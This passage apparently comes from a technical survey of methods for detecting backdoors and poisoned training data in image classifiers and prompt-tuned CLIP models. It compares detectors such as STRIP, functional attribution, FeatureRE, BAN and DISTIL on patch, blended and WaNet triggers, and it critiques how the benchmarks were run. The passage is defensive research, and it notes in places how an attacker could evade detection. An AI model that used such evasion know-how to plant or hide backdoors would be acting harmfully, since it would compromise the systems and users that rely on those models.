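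They also tested what happens when the trusted set is not entirely clean. The model had a blended backdoor with 5% poisoning, and the numbers are AUROCs for detecting the blended trigger:

| Trusted set | Mean | Per-class | Per-class with concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% blended images | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% blended images | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
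| 5% blended images | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% WaNet images | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Blended images in the trusted set make other blended images look normal. This probably weakens the per-class score most, because the network classifies nearly all blended images as "airplane". If the method groups trusted images by predicted class, 125 blended images among 2,500 would make up about a third of the "airplane" group, and a triggered image needs a high correlation with only one group to pass.

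The WaNet images made almost no difference. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute this to the WaNet images using a different mechanism from the blended ones. But if the model had only a blended backdoor, it would probably process a slightly warped frog much like any other frog, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a model with both backdoors.

The method's main practical drawback is the computation it requires. On a single H100 GPU, it took 120 milliseconds per image with 2,000 disturbances, compared with 3 milliseconds for STRIP. Using 250 disturbances cut the time to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy, but results became unstable below 100. These times are for thousands of images processed together. To check images as they arrive, a defender would have to store many disturbed copies of the network or repeat the sampling. The defender also needs access to the weights,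 whereas STRIP needs only the network's predictions.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first, with a threshold low enough to flag most triggered inputs, and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. This would save time, but if an attacker disguised a triggered input's activations well enough to pass the detector, functional attribution would never be applied to that input.

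## How often are triggered images caught, compared with patch triggers?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran several detectors on the same backdoored networks. Each detector did best on the patch trigger, but the gap between patches and spread-out triggers varied widely among detectors. STRIP, which overlays clean images on the input, was almost perfect on patches and failed on WaNet. Functional attribution, which compares how images' losses respond to small changes in the weights, did only slightly worse on WaNet than on patches.

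The networks came from BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues built because researchers tended to test each new attack or defence against only a few others, under conditions that differed from paper to paper. The 2024 version includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets, four network architectures and five poisoning ratios. Anyone can download the trained networks and the triggered images to test a new detector.

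The benchmark's public leaderboard mainly compares defences that repair a network or filter its training data. It had no scores for STRIP and TeCo, two detectors that check incoming images, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran both themselves.

### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

BackdoorBench combines the two effects of a defence into one number, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

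Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the drop in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the drop in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

A detector leaves the network as it was, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues count every flagged picture as one that the network failed to handle. A flagged triggered picture no longer adds to the ASR, and a flagged clean picture no longer adds to clean accuracy. If the detector flags a share $t$ of triggered pictures and a share $f$ of clean ones, whether or not the network's answers are right, the score is

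$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + t \times \text{ASR} - f \times \text{accuracy}}{2}.$$

If a network has an ASR of 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 0.93, and a detector flags 90% of triggered images and 5% of clean ones, the ASR drops by 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and clean accuracy drops by 0.05 × 0.93 = 0.0465. The DER is then (1 + 0.855 − 0.0465)/2 ≈ 0.90.

A perfect detector has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, which gives the maximum score of (1 + ASR)/2, or 0.975 in the example. No detector can score near 1 on a weakly installed backdoor. If the backdoor worked on only half of the triggered pictures, the maximum would be 0.75.

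Low DER scores can also be misleading. A detector that flagged every picture would have a DER of (1 + ASR − accuracy)/2. On CIFAR-10 this is usually close to 0.5, because ASR and accuracy are similar. On Tiny-ImageNet, a normally trained network has a clean accuracy of only 58%, so with an ASR of 98% this useless detector would have a DER of 0.70.

### Scores at 5% poisoning

TeCo corrupts an input image in several ways, such as blurring it, and records how severe each corruption must be before the predicted class changes. Suppose the prediction for a clean frog image changes at severities 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 under five kinds of corruption. For a triggered frog image, it changes at 1, 5, 5, 2 and 5, because some corruptions destroy the trigger quickly and others leave it intact. TeCo flags the triggered image because its severities have a larger standard deviation, 1.7 compared with 0.5 for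 the clean image.

The table gives the average DER over the four datasets, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. All the networks are PreAct-ResNet18s with 5% poisoning. The patch trigger is TrojanNN, a pattern the attacker optimises to excite particular neurons strongly. The two functional attribution rows show the per-class version with concordance, which judges each picture separately, and the version that maps many pictures together.

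| Detector | TrojanNN (patch) | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) | 0.78 (0.50–0.93) | 0.96 (0.93–1.00) | 0.58 (0.50–0.71) |
| TeCo | 0.89 (0.81–0.97) | 0.66 (0.54–0.82) | 0.80 (0.68–0.98) | 0.60 (0.50–0.78) |
| Functional attribution, separately | 0.98 (0.97–1.00) | 0.92 (0.86–0.95) | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) | 0.94 (0.90–0.99) |
| Functional attribution, together | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.99 (0.96–1.00) | 0.96 (0.95–0.99) | 0.93 (0.88–0.98) |

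STRIP's results on WaNet are even worse than the average suggests. It scored 0.500 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 0.599 on CIFAR-100 and 0.711 on Tiny-ImageNet. Flagging every image would have scored about 0.59 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet, given the usual clean accuracies (71% and 58%) and the ASRs implied by other defences' scores (at least 89% and 98%). STRIP therefore probably found nothing useful in warped images on any of the four datasets. TeCo did clearly better only on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 0.778.

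This reading assumes that the search for the best threshold let every detector flag all images, which may not be true. One version of functional attribution scored only 0.500 on Tiny-ImageNet with BPP, the colour-reduction trigger, where flagging every image should have scored higher.

Functional attribution may have scored close to the maximum possible on some WaNet networks. On GTSRB, three of its versions and three leaderboard defences all scored between 0.962 and 0.964, most likely because the highest possible score was about 0.964. That would mean an ASR of about 93%. TrojanNN's ASR must have been almost 100%, since some detectors scored 1.000 on it. Part of the gap between WaNet and the patch in the table therefore reflects how well the attacks worked.

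Across all 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the version of functional attribution that judges pictures separately averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP. The four WaNet networks account for about 61% of that difference. STRIP had the higher average on both TrojanNN and ISSBA, and it is about 40 times faster.

With STRIP, the blended trigger's scores varied most between datasets, from 0.503 on GTSRB to 0.932 on Tiny-ImageNet. A plausible cause is that overlaying a second picture weakens the trigger pattern. BackdoorBench blends in a Hello Kitty image at a ratio of 0.2, and giving STRIP's second picture equal weight halves this to 0.1. Whether a half-strength pattern still activates the backdoor depends on the network. In one network that Chen and colleagues trained, it rarely did.

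Only some methods did poorly on the GTSRB pictures. Functional attribution scored 0.996 on them with a simple mean of the correlations, but 0.704 with the per-class version. On Tiny-ImageNet the per-class version scored slightly higher, at 0.820 against 0.805. Averaged over the four datasets, the simple mean scored 0.91 on the patch, which covers a corner of the picture, and almost the same on the triggers that cover the whole picture, with 0.90 on the blended trigger, 0.92 on ISSBA and 0.90 on WaNet.

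### Removing a backdoor is a different problem

Wu and colleagues found that most defences easily removed the BadNets patch, whereas the blended trigger had a low defence effectiveness rating (DER) on all four datasets. They recommend the blended trigger as a strong baseline, even though it is one of the oldest attacks.

Results for the five leaderboard defences that Lyons Keenan and colleagues included are consistent with this. Averaged over those defences and the four datasets, the DER was 0.69 for the blended trigger, 0.75 for WaNet, 0.80 for TrojanNN and 0.82 for ISSBA. The blended trigger was the hardest to remove, but STRIP, TeCo and the version of functional attribution that maps many pictures together did worse on WaNet than on the blended trigger. A low DER on the leaderboard therefore does not necessarily mean that triggered pictures are hard to recognise.

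### Why does STRIP catch ISSBA here?

STRIP's average of 0.96 on ISSBA seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who introduced the attack and reported that it resists STRIP. The findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues compared ISSBA's entropy only with that of other triggers, not with that of clean pictures.

Image size could also matter. Li and colleagues used images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. An encoder that hides the same 100 bits in a CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer values to work with, so it may have to make changes that are stronger or depend less on the image's content. Such changes would survive an overlay better.

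The encoder may also be a cause. If the noise from BackdoorBench's encoder is as interchangeable between pictures as it was on aligned faces, STRIP should catch it for the same reason it catches a patch. Swapping the noise between pictures on BackdoorBench's own networks would test this.

STRIP did much worse in another experiment. *RPP* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned pictures when some classes are much larger than others, also reports results for balanced classes. Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered pictures flagged, then the share of clean pictures flagged. SCALE-UP, the other detector, multiplies a picture's pixel values by several factors and flags the picture if its predicted class stays the same.

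| Detector | BadNets (patch) | Trojan (patch) | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 98.5% / 10.3% | 33.1% / 11.0% | 84.4% / 15.6% | 48.6% / 19.7% | 13.3% / 29.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 67.4% / 18.8% | 77.1% / 20.1% | 92.5% / 21.2% | 84.2% / 19.9% |

If the ASR and clean accuracy were both near 100%, STRIP's result on ISSBA would correspond to a DER of about 0.64, far below 0.96. Part of the gap must come from the thresholds, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues picked the best threshold for each network. The rest could come from the encoder, the images or the training. Until someone varies these separately, we can't safely say whether STRIP catches ISSBA in general.

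The two experiments gave consistent results on WaNet. In *RPP*, STRIP flagged clean pictures more than twice as often as warped ones, so the warped pictures looked more normal than the clean ones by its measure. SCALE-UP caught most of the warped pictures, so WaNet does not defeat every test that alters the picture and measures how the prediction changes.

Detection rates differ more between the two patch triggers in the table than between many pairs of patch and spread-out triggers. STRIP caught 98.5% of BadNets images but only 33.1% of Trojan images, although it scored 0.99 on BackdoorBench's TrojanNN networks.

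STRIP performed worse on every trigger when class sizes were unequal. At an imbalance ratio of 10, it caught 63.4% of images with BadNets triggers, 28.4% with ISSBA triggers and 6.5% with WaNet triggers. At a ratio of 200, it caught 18.6% of BadNets images and flagged 20.1% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing.

### AUROC for altered versions of the triggers

Pal and colleagues measured the AUROC of several scores for detecting poisoned pictures in a training set that was 10% poisoned. The "SPC" row is the scaling test that SCALE-UP uses, with factors from 2 to 12. ABL flags pictures that the network learns unusually early, and SD-FCT flags pictures whose activations change a lot under rotation or other transformations.

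| Score | CIFAR-10: patch | CIFAR-10: blended | CIFAR-10: WaNet | Tiny-ImageNet: patch | Tiny-ImageNet: blended | Tiny-ImageNet: WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.896 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| SPC | 0.832 | 0.503 | 0.726 | 0.979 | 0.712 | 0.991 |
| ABL | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.844 | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.921 |
| SD-FCT | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.412 | 0.959 | 0.686 | 0.571 |
| Masked SPC | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

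STRIP detected WaNet well here, which would be impossible with its scores on BackdoorBench's networks. The most likely reason is that Pal and colleagues used a jittery warp and apparently left out noise mode, so their networks weren't specifically trained to drop the target label when an overlay disturbed the trigger. They also used twice the poisoning ratio and tested images that the network had trained on, so the lack of noise mode may not fully explain the difference.

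The scaling test was no better than chance on blended images in CIFAR-10. Pal and colleagues found that the pattern disappears when large factors push the pixels to their maximum. At a blend ratio of 0.2, a pixel with a value of 55 becomes 95 where the pattern is white and 44 where it is black. Tripling these values gives 255 (the maximum) and 132, so the pattern remains visible. Multiplying them by 6 instead turns both into 255. The test also makes errors on clean images, because a dark object can keep its shape, and therefore its label, when the image gets brighter.

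Masked SPC, their own method, tries to keep only the part of the picture that carries the trigger. It subtracts a small constant $\tau$ from the pixels, multiplies the result by a mask $m$, and then scales it:

$$x^m = (x - \tau) \odot m, \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{n=2}^{12} \phi_n(x).$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\phi_n(x)$ is 1 if the network gives $n\,x^m$ the same class as the original picture and −1 if it does not. A picture that keeps its class at 8 of the 11 factors scores (8 − 3)/11 ≈ 0.45. The method flags every picture with a positive score, so it needs no clean data to set a threshold.

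The method starts with a mask that covers the whole picture and uses it to flag pictures. It then adjusts the mask so that the flagged pictures keep their predictions under scaling, with a penalty on the mask's size, and repeats both steps. On CIFAR-10, it caught 100% of patch pictures, 99.9% of blended ones and 87.9% of WaNet ones, but it also flagged 10% to 16% of clean pictures.

The WaNet figure is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Two runs that caught every triggered image and one that caught about 64% would produce this average and standard deviation. This fits the finding that WaNet networks vary greatly from one training run to the next.

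A high catch rate may still leave the backdoor in place. Pal and colleagues deleted the flagged pictures and retrained the networks. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method had caught 93.5% of blended pictures, yet the retrained networks had an average attack success rate of 89.3%. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, the average was 32.9%, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. One network at 99% and two at zero would produce roughly those figures.

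### Newer detectors and the choice of dataset

*SCR* compares recent detectors that search a training set for poisoned pictures. Its Tiny-ImageNet experiment uses the same poisoning ratio, 1%, for all four triggers, which makes the comparison between them unusually fair. Each cell again gives the share of triggered pictures flagged and the share of clean pictures flagged.

| Detector | Patch | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
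|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 99.8% / 0.0% | 96.7% / 0.0% | 97.1% / 0.0% | 98.2% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 99.9% / 51.5% | 48.1% / 5.5% | 87.9% / 5.6% | 5.8% / 6.1% |
| SPECTRE | 50.8% / 0.5% | 50.8% / 0.5% | 67.6% / 0.3% | 67.9% / 0.3% |
| PSBD | 93.8% / 11.5% | 83.4% / 3.6% | 86.7% / 3.1% | 4.3% / 2.0% |
| FLARE | 100% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| AGPD | 99.7% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 83.4% / 0.0% |
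| Confusion training | 100% / 0.7% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.2% | 99.6% / 0.2% |
| SCR | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.2% | 99.9% / 0.5% | 99.7% / 0.0% |

PSBD randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how the prediction shifts. FLARE combines activations from many layers, and AGPD uses activation gradients. Confusion training adds clean pictures whose wrong labels keep changing, which makes ordinary pictures hard to fit while the network can still learn the trigger. SCR approximates each picture's activations with a weighted average of those of trusted pictures from the same class, then checks whether many of the remaining differences share a common shift.

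Seven of these eight detectors caught the patch at least as often as any spread-out trigger. Beatrix did so only by also flagging half of the clean images. FLARE was perfect on patches but useless on every other trigger, which a test on patches alone would not have shown.

On CIFAR-10, also at 1% poisoning, the order was nearly reversed, with seven of the eight methods catching blended pictures more often than patch ones. FLARE caught 97.8% of blended pictures and 7.0% of patch ones. One reason may be that 500 small patches installed a weaker backdoor than 500 blended cartoons. The target class also differs between the datasets, with about ten clean pictures for every triggered one on CIFAR-10 and two triggered pictures for every clean one on Tiny-ImageNet. Within each dataset, however, that ratio is the same for both triggers, so it could explain the reversal only if it affects them differently.

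SCR and confusion training caught at least 95% of the triggered images for each of the four triggers on both datasets. A defender can therefore catch spread-out triggers as reliably as patches, at least with access to the training set.

### Fewer poisoned pictures

All the detectors that Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared scored lower when the attacker had poisoned fewer pictures. When 0.1% of the pictures were poisoned (50 in CIFAR-10), the average DER was 0.63 for their best method of judging pictures separately, 0.70 for judging pictures together, and 0.59 for the best competing defence. At 5%, the averages were 0.93, 0.97 and 0.83 respectively.

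Some of this fall would occur even if the detection rates stayed the same. The detector in the first example, which flags 90% of triggered and 5% of clean pictures, scores 0.90 when the ASR is 0.95. If the ASR were 0.20, it would score (1 + 0.18 − 0.0465)/2 ≈ 0.57, and a perfect detector would score only 0.60.

An average DER of 0.70 is possible only if the average ASR was at least 40%. Judging pictures together was almost perfect if the ASR was close to 40%, but missed many pictures if it was close to 100%. Dividing the gain by its maximum, as in (2 × DER − 1)/ASR, would distinguish poor detection from weak backdoors. A weak backdoor may also make detection harder, because the network processes many triggered pictures normally and shows nothing abnormal.

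Defenses can catch triggered images more easily when more of the training set is poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against a patch attack that keeps the correct labels, using it to isolate the 500 most suspicious training images. None of the 500 were poisoned at a 5% poisoning ratio, but all of them were at 10%. The effect is less consistent for spread-out triggers. When Pal and colleagues lowered the ratio from 10% to 5%, masked SPC's catch rate fell from 99.9% to 83.1% on blended images but rose from 87.9% to 99.9% on WaNet.

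### Faults in the benchmark comparison

The BackdoorBench table includes only one patch trigger, TrojanNN, alongside six triggers that cover the whole picture. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out three other attacks that Wu and colleagues class as local triggers. They excluded BadNets because they could not reproduce the attack success rates that BackdoorBench reports for it. They excluded the input-aware attack and an attack that keeps correct labels because the download lacked files needed to rebuild the triggered pictures.

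TrojanNN is an unusual patch trigger because the attacker optimises it to strongly activate the network. A plain white square might be harder or easier to detect. STRIP's results for the two patches in *RPP* differ by 65 percentage points, which is a reason not to treat either patch as typical.

The thresholds also favour the detectors. For each network, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest DER on the test pictures themselves, which a defender cannot do without knowing which pictures carry the trigger. This choice guarantees a score of at least 0.5, because a threshold that flags nothing scores 0.5. The leaderboard defences ran with default settings and could score lower. ABL scored 0.020 against WaNet on GTSRB, which means it destroyed nearly all of the network's clean accuracy.

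A defender could instead choose the threshold that flags 5% of trusted pictures, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest for practical use. If one incoming picture in 10,000 carried a trigger, that threshold would produce about 500 false alarms for each triggered picture. DER doesn't reflect this problem because it gives the two error rates similar weight, no matter how rare attacks are.

Some leaderboard entries are wrong. For Tiny-ImageNet, the clean accuracy and ASR of the BadNets, blended and ISSBA attacks are identical at 0.1% and 1% poisoning, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute to a data entry error. The error does not affect the 5% scores, but it makes the leaderboard unreliable for judging how defence performance changes with the poisoning ratio. Lyons Keenan and colleagues remeasured the ASR and clean accuracy of the networks they used on their own test images, and both were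 within one percentage point of the values for the full test set.

Each score also comes from one downloaded network, so small differences between detectors mean little, especially for WaNet.

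## Can one tell from the model alone that it carries such a trigger?

Someone deciding whether to install a downloaded classifier has its weights and perhaps a few clean images, but no triggered image to examine. A detector must therefore classify the whole model as backdoored or clean. To test it, researchers collect backdoored and clean models and count how many of each it flags. Training each model takes time, so most of these tests use only a few dozen. A result such as 18 out of 20 could easily have been 16 or 20.

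### From pixels to activations

Neural Cleanse searches for a single pixel pattern that sends every image to the target label, but such a pattern cannot reproduce a warp. FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for a pattern in the activations instead. Because a trigger works whatever the image shows, the researchers expect some activations to be nearly the same in all triggered images, while the others vary with the content.

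Suppose a layer has three activations, and the network answers "airplane" whenever the third one is 5. Triggered frogs and ships differ in the first two activations, but they all lie on the plane where the third is 5. In general, if a mask $m$ selects the fixed activations and $t$ holds their values, the triggered images lie on

$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}.$$

Wang and colleagues call $H$ a hyperplane, although strictly it is one only if the mask selects a single activation. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including the patch and WaNet. Most triggered images had a similar total activation in the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the backdoor. This only partly supports the idea, because totals can match when the individual values differ.

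The defender has no triggered images, so FeatureRE trains an image-to-image network $F$ to produce substitutes. $F$ can change each image differently, which lets it imitate a warp or ISSBA's noise. Let $A$ be the classifier up to its last convolutional layer and $B$ the rest. For each possible target $y_t$, the tool solves

$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m \odot t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \text{mean}\big(m \odot A(F(x))\big).$$

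The tool takes the activations of a clean image, replaces the masked ones with their average values over images altered by $F$, and checks whether the rest of the network then predicts $y_t$. $F$ may alter images only slightly, the masked activations must be nearly the same across the altered images, and the mask may cover up to about 5% of the layer. The tool flags the model if the replacement makes the network predict $y_t$ on more than 80% of images.

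On CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class, FeatureRE flagged as backdoored all 20 patch models, 18 of 20 WaNet models and one of 20 clean models. The four older reconstruction tools in the comparison each flagged at most 11 WaNet models. On ImageNet, FeatureRE flagged four of five ISSBA models and none of five clean ones.

An attacker who controls training can weaken the method. When Wang and colleagues penalised a patch backdoor for keeping its activations separate from those of clean images, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65% (guessing would give 50%). The penalty also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by about 7 points.

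### Choosing the most damaging change to the weights

FeatureRE did worse when Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on their own CIFAR-10 networks in *BAN*. It flagged 15 of 20 WaNet models and 14 of 20 patch models. Xu and colleagues argue that such tools depend on "prominent" backdoor features, which differ clearly from those of clean images, and that simple triggers produce less prominent features than WaNet does.

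Their own detector, BAN, disturbs the weights, as functional attribution does, but it looks for the most damaging disturbance instead of sampling random ones. It rescales the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of each neuron, so that the neuron's output becomes

$$h = \sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi)\,b\big).$$

Here $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous layer's output, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are small numbers that BAN adjusts to maximise the loss on clean images. The mistakes this causes spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to fall in the target class in a backdoored one, because the backdoor already makes it easier for small changes to produce that label.

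BAN strengthens this effect with a mask that splits the last activations into a part that supports correct answers and the rest. BAN then passes only the rest to the final layer and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class.

The table shows how many of 20 ResNet-18 networks each tool flagged. BTI-DBF is an earlier tool that also divides the activations with a mask. Xu and colleagues corrected a fault in it for this comparison.

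| Detector | No backdoor | Patch | Blended | WaNet | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| BAN | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Across three network architectures, BAN flagged 59 of 60 models with patch triggers, 55 of 60 with blended triggers, 59 of 60 with WaNet triggers, and no clean models. The experiment did not include ISSBA. Neural Cleanse flagged about half of the WaNet models, although Nguyen and Tran had reported that it failed to detect WaNet on any of their four datasets.

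The evidence for the prominence explanation is mixed. When Xu and colleagues passed only the remainder to the final layer, without disturbing the weights, the loss was 0.26 for the patch, 0.20 for the blended trigger and 2.34 for WaNet. They interpret a high loss as a sign of strong backdoor features. But a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so WaNet's remainder may instead have contained little information about the image.

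They also point to the original BTI-DBF, which flagged only 5 of 20 patch models and no blended ones. But its mask had no size limit and tended to cover everything, leaving nothing else to examine. Penalizing the mask's size fixed most of the problem. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* also found the opposite pattern in ResNet-18, where patch and blended triggers left large differences in the activations, while WaNet and BPP gave mixed results. Newer tools can miss patches, but weak patch features may not be the reason.

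### Searching with an image generator

Trigger reconstruction can also produce false alarms, because a search over all pixel patterns may find an adversarial perturbation that would fool a clean network too. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi et al., 2025) restricts the search to patterns that can be generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps.

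At each step, DISTIL nudges the unfinished image $x_t$ towards a suspected target class and away from a source class, following the gradient

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \frac{f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x_t)}{f(y_{\text{src}} \mid x_t)},$$

where $f$ gives the suspect classifier's probabilities. It also adds a little random noise, which should disrupt a delicate adversarial perturbation more than a real trigger. The tool then adds the finished pattern $\delta$ to images of the source class and computes

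$$\text{score} = \text{mean}_x\big[f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x+\delta) - f(y_{\text{src}} \mid x+\delta)\big].$$

If frogs with the pattern get an average probability of 0.8 for "airplane" and 0.1 for "frog", the score for that pair of classes is 0.7. The model's score is the highest over all pairs. Scoring the pattern requires clean images, but generating it does not.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested BackdoorBench models alongside 100 clean ones. These are the shares of correct verdicts, averaged over CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet:

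| Detector | BadNets (patch) | TrojanNN (patch) | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 76.2% | 48.0% | 60.7% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| BTI-DBF | 82.8% | 80.5% | 85.7% | 72.4% | 85.2% |
| DISTIL | 92.8% | 83.3% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 84.0% |

DISTIL did best on the BadNets patch, but its results on the TrojanNN patch were about the same as on WaNet. Its lead over BTI-DBF disappeared on WaNet, perhaps because DISTIL adds the same pattern to every image and so cannot reproduce a warp.

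Two papers report conflicting results for BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the original version missed all 20 models with blended triggers and cleared all 20 clean ones, an accuracy of 50%. Mirzaei and colleagues report 85.7% for blended triggers. With disagreements this large, a lead of a few points in either paper is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

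### Backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP models

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of a frog", and choosing the closest match. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of prompt tuning that adapts CLIP to a new task without changing its image or text encoder. Instead, a small added network adjusts the texts to suit each encoded picture. A provider paid to train this network can hide a backdoor in it, and tools that look for a corrupted encoder will miss the backdoor.

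WaNet was harder to install in these models than the blended trigger. Over ten datasets, its ASR averaged 92.5% on classes used in the tuning and 81.6% on other classes, compared with 99.7% and 97.7% for the blended trigger. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, WaNet's ASR fell from 86.8% to 44.4%. The added network receives only the encoder's output, so WaNet's partial success suggests that the fixed encoder already responds to slight warps.

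For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern $\delta$ that makes 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled photographs look like that class. The pattern may change each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255. The search maximises the average lead of class $c$ over its closest rival,

$$\text{mean}_x\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} \ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big],$$

where $\ell_c$ is the similarity between the picture and the text for class $c$. If $c$ is the target label, the lead grows quickly and the pattern works on most new photographs. In one WaNet model, the pattern for the target class worked on 73% of them, about 51 percentage points more than the pattern for any other class. The tool combines both signs into an anomaly score and flags a model if one class is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean.

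CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse. It identified the correct target label in all 10 models with blended triggers and 8 of 10 with WaNet triggers. The two WaNet failures were on EuroSAT and a texture dataset, where the attack success rate was also below average. The tool flagged one of the clean models, but there were only ten, so its false-alarm rate remains uncertain.

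A fixed pattern of at most 4 levels seems to activate the same backdoor, though it is neither a warp nor a visible blend. Jindal and colleagues added the reconstructed pattern to correctly labelled pictures and briefly trained the models on them. WaNet's ASR fell from 93.0% to 5.3%, and the blended trigger's from 99.7% to 7.6%. Averaged over all the attacks, ASR was 6.1% after this repair, compared with 47.0% when the patterns were reconstructed for the wrong class.

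### Inspecting the weights without any images

Karayalçin and colleagues propose a test for vision transformers that runs no images through the model. The final layer has a readout vector $c_i$ for each class, and the class's score depends on how far the summary token points in that direction. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so even an early layer can write directly along a readout vector. The test looks for a class that the early layers favour by writing along its readout vector.

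For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream in the first few layers, the test computes the absolute values of $c_i^\top W$. It adds up those above a threshold $t$ to get the class's score $s_i$, then compares the two highest scores:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std of all scores except } s_{\text{top}},\; t)}.$$

The test flags a model as backdoored if $Z > 3$, and the top class is the suspected target. Suppose $t = 0.5$ and four classes score 9, 2, 1 and 0. The last three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so $Z$ is (9 − 2)/0.8 ≈ 9 and the test flags the model. If the top score were 4, $Z$ would be about 2.5 and the test would not flag the model.

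WaNet and BPP models were easy to detect. WaNet's target class stood out for many combinations of the threshold and the number of layers. ISSBA was often borderline, and fewer combinations worked. The test failed completely on the TrojanNN patch. These patterns were roughly the same for all datasets and poisoning ratios. However, Karayalçin and colleagues tried a grid of settings, while a defender would have to choose one without knowing the answer. The test takes about a minute per model, but they expect that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

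### Why the subtle triggers are easier to find here

Most detectors find patches at least as easily as warps, but this test finds warps more easily. Karayalçin and colleagues connect the result to their finding that subtle triggers reach the summary token earlier than fixed patterns do. The network can therefore begin to favour the target label in an early layer. Ordinary pictures need more processing before the network can tell a frog from an airplane, so the early layers have little basis for favouring any class, and the target label stands out.

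If a patch pushes the network towards the target class only in late layers, its effect is hard to distinguish from normal classification. By this reasoning, the test should also miss the blended cartoon, which takes effect late too.

Early arrival at the summary token does not explain everything, because ISSBA's trigger also arrives early, yet ISSBA models are borderline. The network might first represent this trigger in a direction unlike the target's readout vector and convert it later. Comparing each trigger's backdoor direction with the target's readout vector at each layer would test this.

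The reversal may not extend to convolutional networks. In ResNet-18, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* found that patch and blended backdoors were highly concentrated in identifiable channels, while concentration for WaNet and BPP ranged from mixed to high. These results can't be compared directly with a transformer's because the paper's measures are defined for convolutional channels.

It also matters which weights a test examines. DFBScanner, a tool from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, reads only the final layer, where every backdoor must eventually raise the target's score. If a trigger shifts the last activations $f(x)$ by $\delta$, the target $t$ beats another class $j$ when

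$$(w_t - w_j)^\top f(x) + (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j) > 0,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are each class's final weights and bias. Suppose "frog" leads "airplane" by 3 before the biases are added, and the trigger's shift gives "airplane" 2 points back. The bias for "airplane" must then exceed the bias for "frog" by more than 1. Training can meet the condition by enlarging the target's weights, aligning them with the shift or raising the bias.

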